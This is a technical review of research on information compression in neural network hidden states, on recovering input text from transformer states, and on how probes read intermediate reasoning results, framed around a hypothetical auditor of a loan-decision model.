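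They first worked out how large a layer they could measure. The method counts how often each pattern of 0s and 1s occurs. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, and twenty have about a million. With 1,000 inputs and twenty units, almost every input may have a unique pattern. The estimate then stays at about 10 bits, the logarithm of the number of inputs, whatever the true value. In their tests on artificial data, the estimates started to be too low at seven or eight units. They concluded that about 800 inputs are enough for a layer of up to seven units, and 10,000 for up to ten.

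By that standard, several earlier results were unreliable. For example, one study of binary networks measured layers of 20 units. Nothnagel and Geiger also object to the measurements of 8-bit networks, where a layer of eight units has about 10¹⁹ possible states and would need around 10³⁵ samples. This is a fair objection to treating the figures for handwritten digits as estimates for digits in general. It is weaker for the 2017 task, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs and had no larger population to estimate. Other estimators also have limits. Spiridonov and colleagues mention one that its developers could not extend to layers as wide as those in standard image networks.

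To measure compression, Nothnagel and Geiger compared the highest information a layer reached with its average over the last 50 epochs:

compression factor = (highest value − final average) / highest value.

A layer that peaked at 8 bits and ended at 6 would score 25%. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and a large majority of the experiments scored 25% or more. In one digit-classification network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart. It had lost most of the detail that distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another, and even a better probe could not have recovered that detail from that layer.

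This is real compression, but it doesn't match the sequence described in 2017. In the networks the paper examines most closely, information was highest at the first epoch, probably because random starting weights give binary units random patterns. There was therefore no early rise for a later phase to reverse. The compression factor can't show whether a layer followed the 2017 sequence, because it is positive whenever the layer's information ends below its peak, even if that information is rising again in the last epochs.

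Compression was associated with higher accuracy in some cases and lower accuracy in others. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 rank correlations between a layer's final information and the network's accuracy on held-out examples, pooling networks with different penalties on large weights. A correlation of −1 would mean that networks with less information always did better, and +1 that they always did worse. Twelve correlations were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. They ranged from −0.76, for one design on handwritten digits, to +0.86, for another on clothing. On the 2017 task, the two layers small enough to measure reliably had correlations of about +0.5, so the more compressed networks tended to do worse.

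That doesn't show that compression is harmful. As Nothnagel and Geiger note, a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by dropping something the task needs. A heavy penalty on the weights can leave a network unable to learn the task, which may lower both its information and its accuracy. Their study also covers only the narrowest layers of small networks, because that is where the counting works.

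### What is left of the 2017 claims

The two-phase claim accurately describes some networks. Small tanh networks do gather inputs with the same label into clusters late in training, which appears as compression when measured with suitable bins or noise. In networks that round heavily or have built-in noise, information about the input can really fall. But whether it falls depends on the activation function, the starting weights and the penalties used in training, and the order of the phases can also differ. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tracked a noisy network for handwritten digits that was closer to practical size. They saw several fitting and compression phases, which they link to changes in how quickly the error was falling.

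The claim that compression causes good generalisation has held up less well. Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient, since networks can generalise well without compressing and can overfit even when they compress. It may still help in some cases. For example, some penalties on the weights produce both compression and better performance, although the penalty could be improving performance in another way. These findings don't contradict Tishby and Zaslavsky's mathematical bound, which only limits how badly a network can do.

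The claim about the noise of stochastic gradient descent is the weakest of the three. Networks compress without that noise and often fail to compress when it is present. The noise could still affect how much they compress, but that is a much smaller role than the theory claimed. Geiger cites one study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam, another common training method.

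### What clustering means for someone reading the states

When a model's intermediate states cluster closely, an auditor needs to measure them precisely to find any differences that remain. Suppose a loan model has pushed all its rejected applicants close together, and one hidden unit has the value 0.99991 for an applicant who failed the savings rule and 0.99999 for one whom the model rejected because of age. The evidence is still there, because an auditor who subtracts 0.9999 and multiplies by 10,000 gets 0.1 and 0.9, which are easy to tell apart. But a probe might miss the difference, especially if its training discourages large weights, and its failure would look like evidence that the model had erased the reason for the rejection.

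Whether the auditor can do this depends on the format of the saved numbers. A 32-bit file keeps both values. In the standard 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995, so both values become exactly 1. If the model itself runs at 16 bits, that unit never held the difference between them. If the model runs at 32 bits and the lender stores the states at 16 bits to save space, the lender destroyed evidence that the model had kept.

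A difference this small may also have had no effect on the verdict. It would matter only if later layers amplified it, and an auditor can check whether they do by changing the value and letting the model continue. Clustering therefore makes it more likely that a detail is present but unused, though it doesn't prove this in any particular case.

What an auditor can recover also depends on which layer they read and how much of it. In the noiseless handwritten-digit network that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, the first two layers did little to cluster images of the same digit, and most of the clustering appeared in the third and fourth. Details that separate two cases with the same outcome may therefore be easier to read in earlier layers. Reading a whole layer can succeed where reading one unit fails. By a binned measure, most units in the third layer lost information during training. But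 the hidden layers as a whole still gave nearly every one of the 10,000 images its own pattern, even when the researchers recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative.

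## Do modern networks discard information about their input?

Most of the networks in that dispute were tiny by current standards, and none was a large language model. Two more recent papers study large language models and seem to contradict each other. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Is Forgetting* that language models gain information about their input early in training and lose some of it later, as Tishby's theory predicts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers lose no information about their input. Different texts produce different hidden states, and an algorithm can recover the exact text from those states.

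Conklin and colleagues ask how similar the states for different words are on average, while Nikolaou and colleagues ask whether two texts ever produce exactly the same state.

### Compression during pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Most release only the finished weights, but the makers of OLMo2, a family of open models, also published copies saved during training. Conklin and colleagues measured those copies.

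Conklin and colleagues used a coarser method than the 2017 one, because sorting every unit into bins would have taken too much memory. The largest OLMo2 model has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per hidden state, so with 50 bins per number, a single 512-token text would need a table of 8.4 billion entries. Instead, they scale each hidden state to length 1, which leaves only its direction, and give it a weight for each of 100 random directions. The weights are larger for directions closer to the state's own, and they add up to 1. They then average the weights over all the states in a layer. The entropy of this average, H(T), is high when the states spread evenly over the 100 directions and low when they cluster around a few.

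To bring in the input, they repeat the calculation for one token at a time, for example using only the states at positions where the token is "savings". If those states cover a narrower range of directions than states in general, the token and the direction are related. The measured information is

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σₓ P(x) H(T|x),

where P(x) is how often token x occurs. Conklin and colleagues average the result over the layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, log 100, which puts it between 0 and 1. They also run versions in which X includes one, two or three preceding tokens, and they calculate I(Y;T) in the same way from the tokens that follow.

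Conklin and colleagues applied this to 10,000 web texts. In OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model, information about the following tokens rose early in training. As the model's prediction error leveled off, information about the current token fell, while information about the following token held roughly steady. When X and Y covered three or four tokens, both fell. They suggest that this is because the text before a given point is much like the text after it, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

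The 32-billion-weight model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-weight model gained information and then fluctuated without compressing much. In Pythia, an older family trained on far less text, the 6.9-billion-weight model was still gaining information late in training, while the 1.4-billion-weight model compressed. The compression phase therefore seems to depend on both model size and the amount of training text. For OLMo2 7B, the pattern also held with 50 directions and with two other sets of texts.

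Conklin and colleagues describe the finished models as close to optimal compression, which is the limiting curve on Tishby's information plane. They couldn't calculate that curve for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so they assumed a straight line on which I(X;T) equals I(Y;T). Across 47 open models, those closer to the line tended to score better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This correlation doesn't revive the claim that compression causes good performance, because better training could produce both.

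### What the estimate leaves out

The method ignores the length of a hidden state, so two states that point the same way count as identical. With 100 directions, it can register at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per layer. The highest score for the current token in any finished open model was 0.15, or about one bit. Picking out one text from 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, which is more than the method could register even if every text had a unique state.

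The analysis also covers at most four tokens of input at a time, so it can't show whether the state at the word "rejected" holds the applicant's savings, which appeared 800 tokens earlier. Conklin and colleagues attribute whatever short sequences don't explain to the wider context, but they can't break it down because longer sequences are too rare in their sample. They say their figure allows comparisons between models on the same texts but does not estimate the true entropy of the states.

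A fall in this figure therefore means the states for different tokens cover more similar ranges of directions. It doesn't show that an auditor could no longer tell two loan files apart.

### Why two texts almost never share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues consider the hidden state at the last token of a text, in the final layer. They prove that the map from texts to these states is injective, meaning that no two texts share a state. The proof starts by treating the squared distance between the final states of any two different texts as a function of the model's weights.

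If the parts of the model are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is zero either for every setting of the weights or only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting that separates the texts. For example, an attention head can find the first token where the texts differ and copy it to the last position. The weights that make the texts collide therefore occupy no volume, so random starting weights have zero probability of being among them.

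The probability that training moves the weights onto that set and causes a collision is zero for any finite number of steps. A step of gradient descent only stretches and bends the space of weights, except on another set with no volume, so it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are only finitely many pairs of texts to rule out.

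The proof needs several conditions:

- The activation functions must be smooth. GELU, a common choice in language models, qualifies, but ReLU doesn't.
- The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution.
- The step sizes in training must lie between 0 and 1.

A designer could still force a collision, for instance by giving two words the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the model).

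Computers don't quite meet these conditions, because they round. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer but notes that it doesn't cover training in finite precision. Counting also shows that the theorem can't hold exactly for long texts. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some texts must share a state. But nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so this is weak evidence about real loan files.

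Nikolaou and colleagues tested directly whether different ordinary texts produce the same final state. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared about 5 billion pairs of final states in each model. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and added each token in the vocabulary in turn to each text. They compared more than 343 billion of the resulting pairs per model in GPT-2-small and a small Google model, and again found no collisions.

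Reducing the precision of the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions either. Rounding the states themselves is riskier. When von Strauss rounded stored states to 8 bits per number, every text in the sample still had its own state. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, mostly in the deeper layers. This rounding used one scale per layer, set by the layer's largest number, and a more careful method might cause fewer collisions.

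### Working back to the text

If every text has its own states, one can in principle recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer. Because a state depends only on the current token and those before it, SIPIT can recover the text one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first position until one reproduces the saved state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. At worst, it tests the whole vocabulary at every position. In practice, it chooses which tokens to try first using gradients, which show how to change a guess to bring its state closer to the saved one.

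On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2-small's states, in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered every 10-token text in about 549 seconds, after testing an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, a 500-token loan file would take more than seven hours on one graphics processor, which is practical for a single complaint but not for every application a lender receives.

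Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a method that is slower than SIPIT but makes it easier to see why recovery fails. SIPIT checks a real token at every step of its search, whereas this method adjusts an artificial embedding, which need not match any real token, until the model produces nearly the right state. It then tests the nearest real tokens and chooses one. In GPT-2-small, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly. With twice as many search steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5%, though on a smaller sample.

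SIPIT recovered all 100 texts used to compare the two methods, so the other method's failures didn't come from missing information. SIPIT was also 27 to 47 times faster. Most of the other method's errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. The same method recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. In a loan file, it would therefore be more likely to miss an "of" than the figure $12,000.

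Słowikowski and Majewski also found a way to check a recovery without seeing the original. They run the recovered tokens through the model and compare the resulting states with the saved ones. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. They tested only GPT-2-small and very short English texts, but the check doesn't depend on the search method.

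### One state instead of all of them

The search is easy with a state for every position because SIPIT can identify each token before moving to the next. For a 500-token text and a vocabulary of 128,000, it needs at most 64 million tests. Someone with only the last state would have to consider every combination of 500 tokens. The theorem implies that this state identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the text from it to future work.

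Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much of the input text can be recovered in practice from that one state. He froze a language model, took its final state at the last token, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from it. The table gives the share of tokens that the second network got right.

| Length of text | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights |
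|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 5.3% | 5.6% |

At 512 tokens, this is hardly better than the 4.7% that Badger's method recovered from a small transformer with random weights. The size of the state doesn't explain the poor result. A small transformer that Badger trained specifically to pack its input into one state and unpack it again reproduced 95% of the tokens in 256-token texts. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so ordinary training does little to make a model keep the whole text in a form that another network can read.

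These percentages measure how much information a decoder with a limited training budget can extract. They don't contradict the theorem, which concerns a reader of unlimited skill. An auditor who saved only the state at "rejected" probably can't reconstruct the loan file by this method, even though no other ordinary file would have produced exactly that state.

### How both findings can be true

A difference between two hidden states can be large enough to identify a text but too small to noticeably affect the measure that Conklin and colleagues use. For example, if a model has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and two states, scaled to length 1, are 0.0001 apart, their similarities to a random direction typically differ by about 0.0001/√4096, or 0.0000016. With the settings Conklin and colleagues use for a model of this size, that changes each of the 100 weights by about 0.03%. The two states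 are practically the same for the estimate, but 32-bit numbers can easily record the difference between them, and SIPIT could use it to choose between two tokens.

Most texts have states much further apart than that, but the estimate still doesn't measure whether each state is unique, because it first averages all the states for "savings". If 10,000 loan files contain the word, each can have its own state at that position, and their average can still be close to the average for "income". During training, these averages can grow more alike without any two states becoming equal.

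Von Strauss's measurements fit this explanation. He trained a small GPT-2 model and tracked how close each text's final state was to that of its nearest neighbor. Throughout training, the closest 1% of texts had a neighbor within about 20% of the average length of a state, with no steady rise or fall. This evidence is indirect, because Conklin and colleagues found little compression in some small models anyway. Von Strauss also found that in longer texts, the pairs of states that were hardest to tell apart differed less per differing token. Changing a single figure in a long file may therefore alter the final state only slightly, even if the change is enough to identify the file.

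### Image networks

The nine image networks that Spiridonov and colleagues studied seem to lose much more. Each layer reads small patches of the previous layer's output. The researchers trained a linear decoder to rebuild each patch from the layer's output at that location, and scored it by the share of the patches' variation that it reproduced. The score was about 1.0 at the first layer that reads more than one position at a time. By the last such layer, it had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the networks, and to 0.66 and 0.79 in the other two.

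Each score compares a layer with its own input, which earlier layers have already transformed, so a score of 0.2 in the last layer doesn't mean that 80% of the photograph is gone. The score leaves out what an auditor could learn from neighboring locations, whose patches overlap, and from the shortcuts that carry values around layers in some networks. More powerful decoders recovered more from the layers that narrow their input, so these scores are lower limits.

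Much of the loss follows from the shape of the layers. Four layers in one network, ResNet50, each turn 1,152 numbers into 128. Three scored between 0.38 and 0.52, but the fourth scored 0.85. Its input varied mainly along about 450 directions, compared with roughly 870 to 970 for the other three, so it had less variation to fit into 128 numbers. Training made a smaller difference. In 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, the trained weights preserved less than random weights did, but the average gap was never more than about 0.1.

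Spiridonov and colleagues encountered the infinite-precision problem from the 2017 dispute when they checked their score on simple black-and-white patches. A layer's exact output identifies such a patch, so they had to add noise to measure any loss. Their main result is therefore closer to Badger's than to a disproof of injectivity.

### Structure that appears and then fades

Training can also rearrange states so that a visible pattern disappears while the fact behind it is still easy to read. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, an input might contain an ID number, "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct answer was the label "red circle". Two colors and four shapes gave eight labels. Nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" had anything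 in common.

Early in training, the models nevertheless placed red things near other red things, and circles near other circles. This pattern faded after thousands more passes through the data, as the states gathered into one cluster per label. In the larger models, the eight clusters ended up nearly equidistant, so a red circle was about as far from a red square as from a blue star. Larger models showed both the early pattern and its later loss more strongly.

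A linear probe could still pick out the four red clusters in the finished model perfectly. The eight clusters are equally spaced, so they are the corners of a regular shape in seven dimensions, and a flat boundary can separate any group of corners from the rest. Someone who looked only at which states were close together might conclude that the model had lost the information about color. The difference between dark red and light red is more at risk, because the label doesn't depend on it and states with the same label move toward a single point.

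A loan model trained only on approval decisions might likewise group applicants by low savings or low income at first, then merge all the rejected ones into a single group. Zhao and colleagues caution that their models saw the same examples many times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text once. They also found that the earlier grouping could stay visible in the middle layers after it had faded near the output.

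### What the recovered text leaves unexplained

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, missing information can't be the reason. This is reasonable for any fact that follows from the text, as long as the states are exact. A state that identifies the loan file also determines whether the applicant's savings were below $15,000, since anyone who recovered the file could check.

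But the model may never have made that check. The theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights that has learned nothing about loans or even English. Its states also identify the file and determine the answer to the savings question in the same sense, although the model can't compare two numbers.

A detail can also help to identify the text without mattering much to the output. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) found in five models that the directions that distinguish the states of different texts overlap only partly with the directions to which the model's predictions are sensitive. If one model rejected the applicant because of savings and another because of age, SIPIT could recover the same file, word for word, from either model's states.

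## What happens to an intermediate result after the model has used it?

A recovered loan file shows an auditor what the model read, but the auditor also needs to know what the model worked out from it, such as whether the savings met the rule. Chun and colleagues tracked results of this kind through the hidden states of models that reason in writing. Each result was easy to separate just before the model wrote it down, hard to separate soon afterwards, and easier again when a later step depended on it. A trained probe could still read the result for some time after it became hard to separate.

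### Problems with a known answer at every step

The main task was to evaluate logical expressions such as (True AND False) OR (True XOR True). Both brackets are false, so the whole expression is false. Chun and colleagues treated each expression as a tree in which every operator is a node that passes its result up to a parent node. The largest trees have 31 nodes on five levels, with 16 at the bottom feeding 8 above them, then 4, 2 and 1. They generated 256 of these expressions, half of them true.

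Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model with 8 billion weights, was prompted to solve the nodes in numerical order and to write a header, a line of logic and a result for each. It got all 31 nodes right in 98.0% of the expressions and the final answer right in 99.2%. When it had to answer immediately, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it needs the written steps to solve this task reliably.

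The second task is closer to the loan case. A short paragraph gives an applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, along with irrelevant details. The model checks four criteria, combines them in pairs with AND or OR, and then combines the two results into a verdict. Ministral got every step right for all 256 applicants when it filled in a template. When it wrote its own sentences instead, it reached the right verdict for 83.2% of applicants.

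Chun and colleagues also ran the logic task on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which got 96.9% of the final answers right, and gpt-oss-20b, which got 78.1%. They ran the freer eligibility test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 64.8%. The same rise and fall appeared in all three models, though the evidence from the two less accurate ones is weaker.

### Manifold capacity

To measure how separable a result is, Chun and colleagues stop at the same point in all 256 solutions, for example just before the model writes the result of node 5. They take one layer's hidden state at that point in each solution and group the 256 states by whether node 5 is true or false. Then they calculate how many dimensions it takes to keep the two groups apart.

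The idea is to project the states onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, much as a lamp projects a solid object onto a flat wall. If the two groups are far apart, a flat boundary can still separate their projections when very few dimensions remain. If the groups are tangled together, separating them takes many more. N* is the number of dimensions at which separation typically becomes possible, and the manifold capacity is

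α = 2/N*,

where 2 is the number of groups. If 20 dimensions are enough, α is 0.1. Points scattered at random need about half as many dimensions as there are points, so for 256 states with meaningless labels N* would be about 128 and α about 0.016.

N* can be calculated without trying out any projections. Chun and colleagues reverse the sign of every state in the "false" group. If a flat boundary separates the groups well, the states now all point in roughly the same direction. Adding them together in every possible proportion fills out a cone, which is narrow if the states agree and wide if they don't. N* is the average squared length of a random vector's projection onto this cone:

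N* = average of ‖projection of t onto the cone‖²,

where each entry of t comes from a standard normal distribution. A narrow cone captures little of a random vector, so N* is small and the capacity is high.

This method has no classifier to train and no settings to choose. That is an advantage here because there are only 256 states, and each has thousands of numbers. A linear classifier can fit almost any labels on such data, even arbitrary ones, so its score depends on how the researchers trained and tested it.

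The groups are based on each node's correct result, which may differ from the model's result. Ministral was nearly always right, so the difference hardly matters in these experiments, but it would matter to an auditor examining a decision that may be wrong.

### One result through time

In a four-level tree, nodes 5 and 6 feed node 11. The model solves node 5, then works through nodes 6 to 10 before it uses node 5's result. At layer 20 of Ministral, the capacity for node 5 starts to rise when the model begins writing that node's inputs. It peaks just before the model writes "True" or "False", so the result is represented in the hidden state before it appears in the text. The capacity then drops quickly to near chance level, and rises again to a lower peak when the model reaches node 11.

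The eligibility task shows the same pattern, but it is a weaker test of how long results last. Each of the four criteria feeds a group that the model evaluates immediately or one step later, so most results have little time to fade before the model uses them.

The result's separability starts to rise in layers 13 to 15, while the model is writing the node's header and line of logic. The rise reaches all layers just before the model writes the result. Afterwards, the result stays separable in the early layers as part of the recent text. It quickly loses separability in the middle layers, and in layers 16 to 32 it is no longer easily separable.

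These changes all occur at new positions in the text, so an auditor who reruns the model can still read the earlier peak. (Looped transformers, which overwrite their states, are different: according to *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), the ones it tested compute intermediate answers exactly but don't keep them.)

Chun and colleagues tested whether the results of nodes 5 and 6 become more separable in the second rise only because the model is about to write them. Ministral normally copies out both values when it evaluates node 11, so they told it to leave those values out and, in a stricter version, to replace the whole line of logic with 15 asterisks. The capacity for the two inputs still rose. It also rose in the eligibility task when asterisks hid the logic for each group, and Ministral still got every applicant right.

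This rules out the trivial explanation, but it doesn't show that the model carried the results forward without help from the text. The line "Result: True" under node 5 was still available to the model. The model probably used it, because the more strongly the model attended to an input's result line, the more separable that input was at the time (a correlation of 0.723). The second peak may therefore be a fresh copy of the result from the earlier position.

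### Retention and readiness

While Ministral worked on the two nodes after the one it had just solved, linear probes could still read the earlier result with more than 90% accuracy, even though the result's manifold capacity had already fallen almost to chance. The result was therefore still present in those later states, and an auditor with enough labeled examples could train a linear probe to read it.

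The two measurements can disagree because they treat direction differently. Suppose the result shifts the hidden state slightly along one direction, while the state varies widely along many others. A trained probe can learn the useful direction and ignore the rest. A random projection mixes all the directions, so the larger variation obscures the small shift. In Chun and colleagues' terms, the probe measures retention (whether the result is still encoded) and manifold capacity measures readiness (whether it is arranged for immediate use).

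They also suggest that once the model has finished a step, it rotates the result out of the directions it uses for active work, which frees those directions for the next step. As evidence, they report that one direction separates true from false when the model solves a node, and another, mostly at right angles to the first, separates them when the parent node uses the result. The states also vary along only about ten dimensions throughout the reasoning, which fits with the model keeping few results ready at a time.

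The measurements support the difference between retention and readiness better than they support rotation. Chun and colleagues compared directions at the two peaks, but a result may need a different direction at each peak simply because its role changes from the answer to the current step at node 5 to one of two inputs at node 11. All left-hand inputs shared one direction and all right-hand inputs shared another, wherever they were in the tree. A more direct test would track the size and direction of the true–false difference from one step to the next.

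A result could also become less separable without any rotation, because its influence fades. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measures how much a prompt still shifts the hidden states when the model processes the same continuation. The shift shrinks roughly as a power of the text's length. As the text grows, attention spreads over more tokens, so each one receives less. Compensating for this dilution removes the fading or even reverses it. Dilution alone probably doesn't explain a sharp drop within a few tokens, but it could account for some of the slower decline in the probes' accuracy.

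Hidden states that vary along few dimensions have not necessarily lost information. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states in deeper layers vary along fewer dimensions, often fewer than ten, while a measure they call information volume rises. This measure isn't mutual information, so the result doesn't prove that the states hold more bits, but it shows that how many dimensions the states vary along and how much information they hold are separate questions.

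The probe's success may reflect the model's written reasoning rather than a hidden record of the decision. The model had already written each result, and later positions could pick up a trace of that word. The written result, the correct result and the model's internal result were nearly always the same, so Chun and colleagues' probes can't distinguish them. If an auditor's probe finds "savings rule not met" a few steps after the model wrote it, the probe may only be detecting a trace of that text. It would provide independent evidence only if it could also reveal cases where the text and the computation disagree.

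Chun and colleagues also did not test whether changing the separable pattern changes the answer. The timing suggests that the model uses the result at both peaks, but their experiments don't establish this. They compared probes with capacity only for Ministral on the logic task, and all the models they tested have 20 billion weights or fewer. They leave open whether the same pattern appears in models above 70 billion weights or in reasoning without a fixed tree, such as competition mathematics. Capacity measures only separation by a flat boundary, so a result stored like the XOR example would seem to be gone even though it was still present.

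### A value that the usual probe misses

The probes' accuracy eventually falls too, but an auditor can't conclude from this alone that the result has disappeared. A recent re-test of another probing study shows why. In the original study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They trained a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe read B with 50.5% accuracy before the model began its written reasoning and 100% during it. The other models gave similar results, so Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out these values only as they write.

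Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and checked the method on values that the model doesn't have to compute, such as the 2 and the 3 in "B=2+3", which are given in the problem above. At the last token of the question, the standard probe read the second digit with 99.8% accuracy but the first with only 59%. The 90% rule would count the first digit as missing, yet a different kind of probe read it with 100% accuracy at the same token.

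That probe uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Merin makes versions of one question that differ only in the digit of interest and runs the model on each. Subtracting the average of their hidden states from each one removes everything the versions have in common, such as the names and the wording, and leaves the effect of the digit. A probe trained on these differences can read the digit in families of questions that were not in its training data.

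Merin added the 59% comparison after the planned analyses, but a larger planned study found the same gap. That study used school mathematics problems and varied the last digit of one number, so a guess had a 10% chance of being right. At the last token before the answer, standard probes of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 13% and 27%, depending on the layer, while minimal-pair probes averaged 85%. Training the standard probe on about 45,000 questions raised its best score to only 52%. The digit's effect on the hidden state was small, and differences between questions produced much larger changes along the same directions.

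Here the information is present but hard to read. To check whether a hidden state still reflects the applicant's savings, an auditor could run the model on copies of the loan file that differ only in that figure, then compare the states. Even one altered copy may help. When Merin subtracted a single version instead of the average of all ten, the probe still scored between 65% and 90% across four models. But this requires access to the model, because an auditor with only a single saved state has nothing to compare it with.

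A trace of the $12,000 savings figure at the verdict also doesn't show that the model compared it with $15,000. Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the question, including the color of some benches in an irrelevant sentence.

### Values that are readable but unused

A model can also keep a value after the value stops being useful. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (Webb and Ramapuram, 2026) introduces Cadmus, a transformer with 280 million weights that learns to write short arithmetic programs. In one experiment, five instructions compute a number, five more compute another, and the eleventh compares the two. The comparison replaces both numbers with a 1 or a 0, so the program itself no longer stores them.

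After the eleventh instruction, linear probes on the model's final layer could still read both numbers, with only slightly lower accuracy than before. Accuracy had dipped while the model was working out the second number, and recovered once both were complete. Webb and Ramapuram suggest that the model may not need to forget the numbers immediately, or that they may still help it predict what comes next in the program. The instructions that produced the numbers are also still in the model's context, so later positions can draw on them.

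The model keeps these values after the program no longer needs them, which counts against the idea that models always clear finished results promptly. But Webb and Ramapuram did not change the stored values to see whether the model's later output depends on them. They also did not measure manifold capacity, so the values could have lost readiness in Chun and colleagues' sense.

Merin made such a change in a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". This requires identifying the country, which the text never mentions. At the last token of the city's name, Merin replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes the country with the corresponding part from a city in another country. The model then named the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases, which shows that the hidden state at that position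 encodes the country and that the model uses it.

From layer 12 onward, a simple probe could still identify the country from the hidden state at the end of the sentence with 92% to 100% accuracy. Yet replacing that entire hidden state after layers 8, 12 and 16 never changed the model's answer. The country could be read at both positions, but the model used it only at the first. An auditor relying on a probe alone could not have told which position the model used.

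Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar mismatch in small transformers trained to convert numbers between bases. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model had to report

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B.

For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digit at position 1 is 15. The formula suggests that the model would first divide N by B^D, then round down and take the remainder. This seems to be supported by a linear probe at the position of D, which reproduced 96% of the variation in N/B^D.

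Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the answer positions read from D's position with the information they would have read in another problem. If the model were passing on N/B^D, a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. A different D changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotient was readable at D's position, but the model used only the value of D from there to produce the answer. A wider search found that information about N, B and D mostly moved through the model separately and was combined late, although the model could still have used the quotient on a route they didn't test.

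Much of the readable structure was present before training. In some cases, a probe could recover the intermediate quantities from an untrained network nearly as well as from the trained one. An auditor who finds an intermediate result about savings in a loan model's states should therefore check whether a probe can also recover it from an untrained network with the same design.

### Results that the model never recorded

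Sometimes an auditor looks for an intermediate result that the model never formed. For example, an applicant's file might list an opening balance followed by a year of deposits and withdrawals. An accountant would update the balance after each transaction, and an auditor might look for those running totals in the model's states, but studies of how models track changing facts suggest that models often don't calculate them.

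In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that described seven boxes and their contents, gave instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ended by asking what was in one of the boxes. At that point, linear probes of CodeLlama-13B detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information about one box once the question identifies it, rather than keeping a full record and updating it with each instruction.

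Given the minimal-pair results, low probe scores alone can't establish that the model lacks a full record. But Tang and colleagues also identified a shortcut that should cause specific mistakes. When an instruction removes an object, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name, which makes the object less likely to appear in the answer for any box. So if a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat, the model should wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Deleting the tag from the hidden state brought the object back in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

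A model with an accurate record of each box would not make this mistake. The tag is also better evidence for an auditor than a reconstructed list of contents would be. It is at the word "hat" in the instruction, far from the answer, and it explains why the model got the answer wrong.

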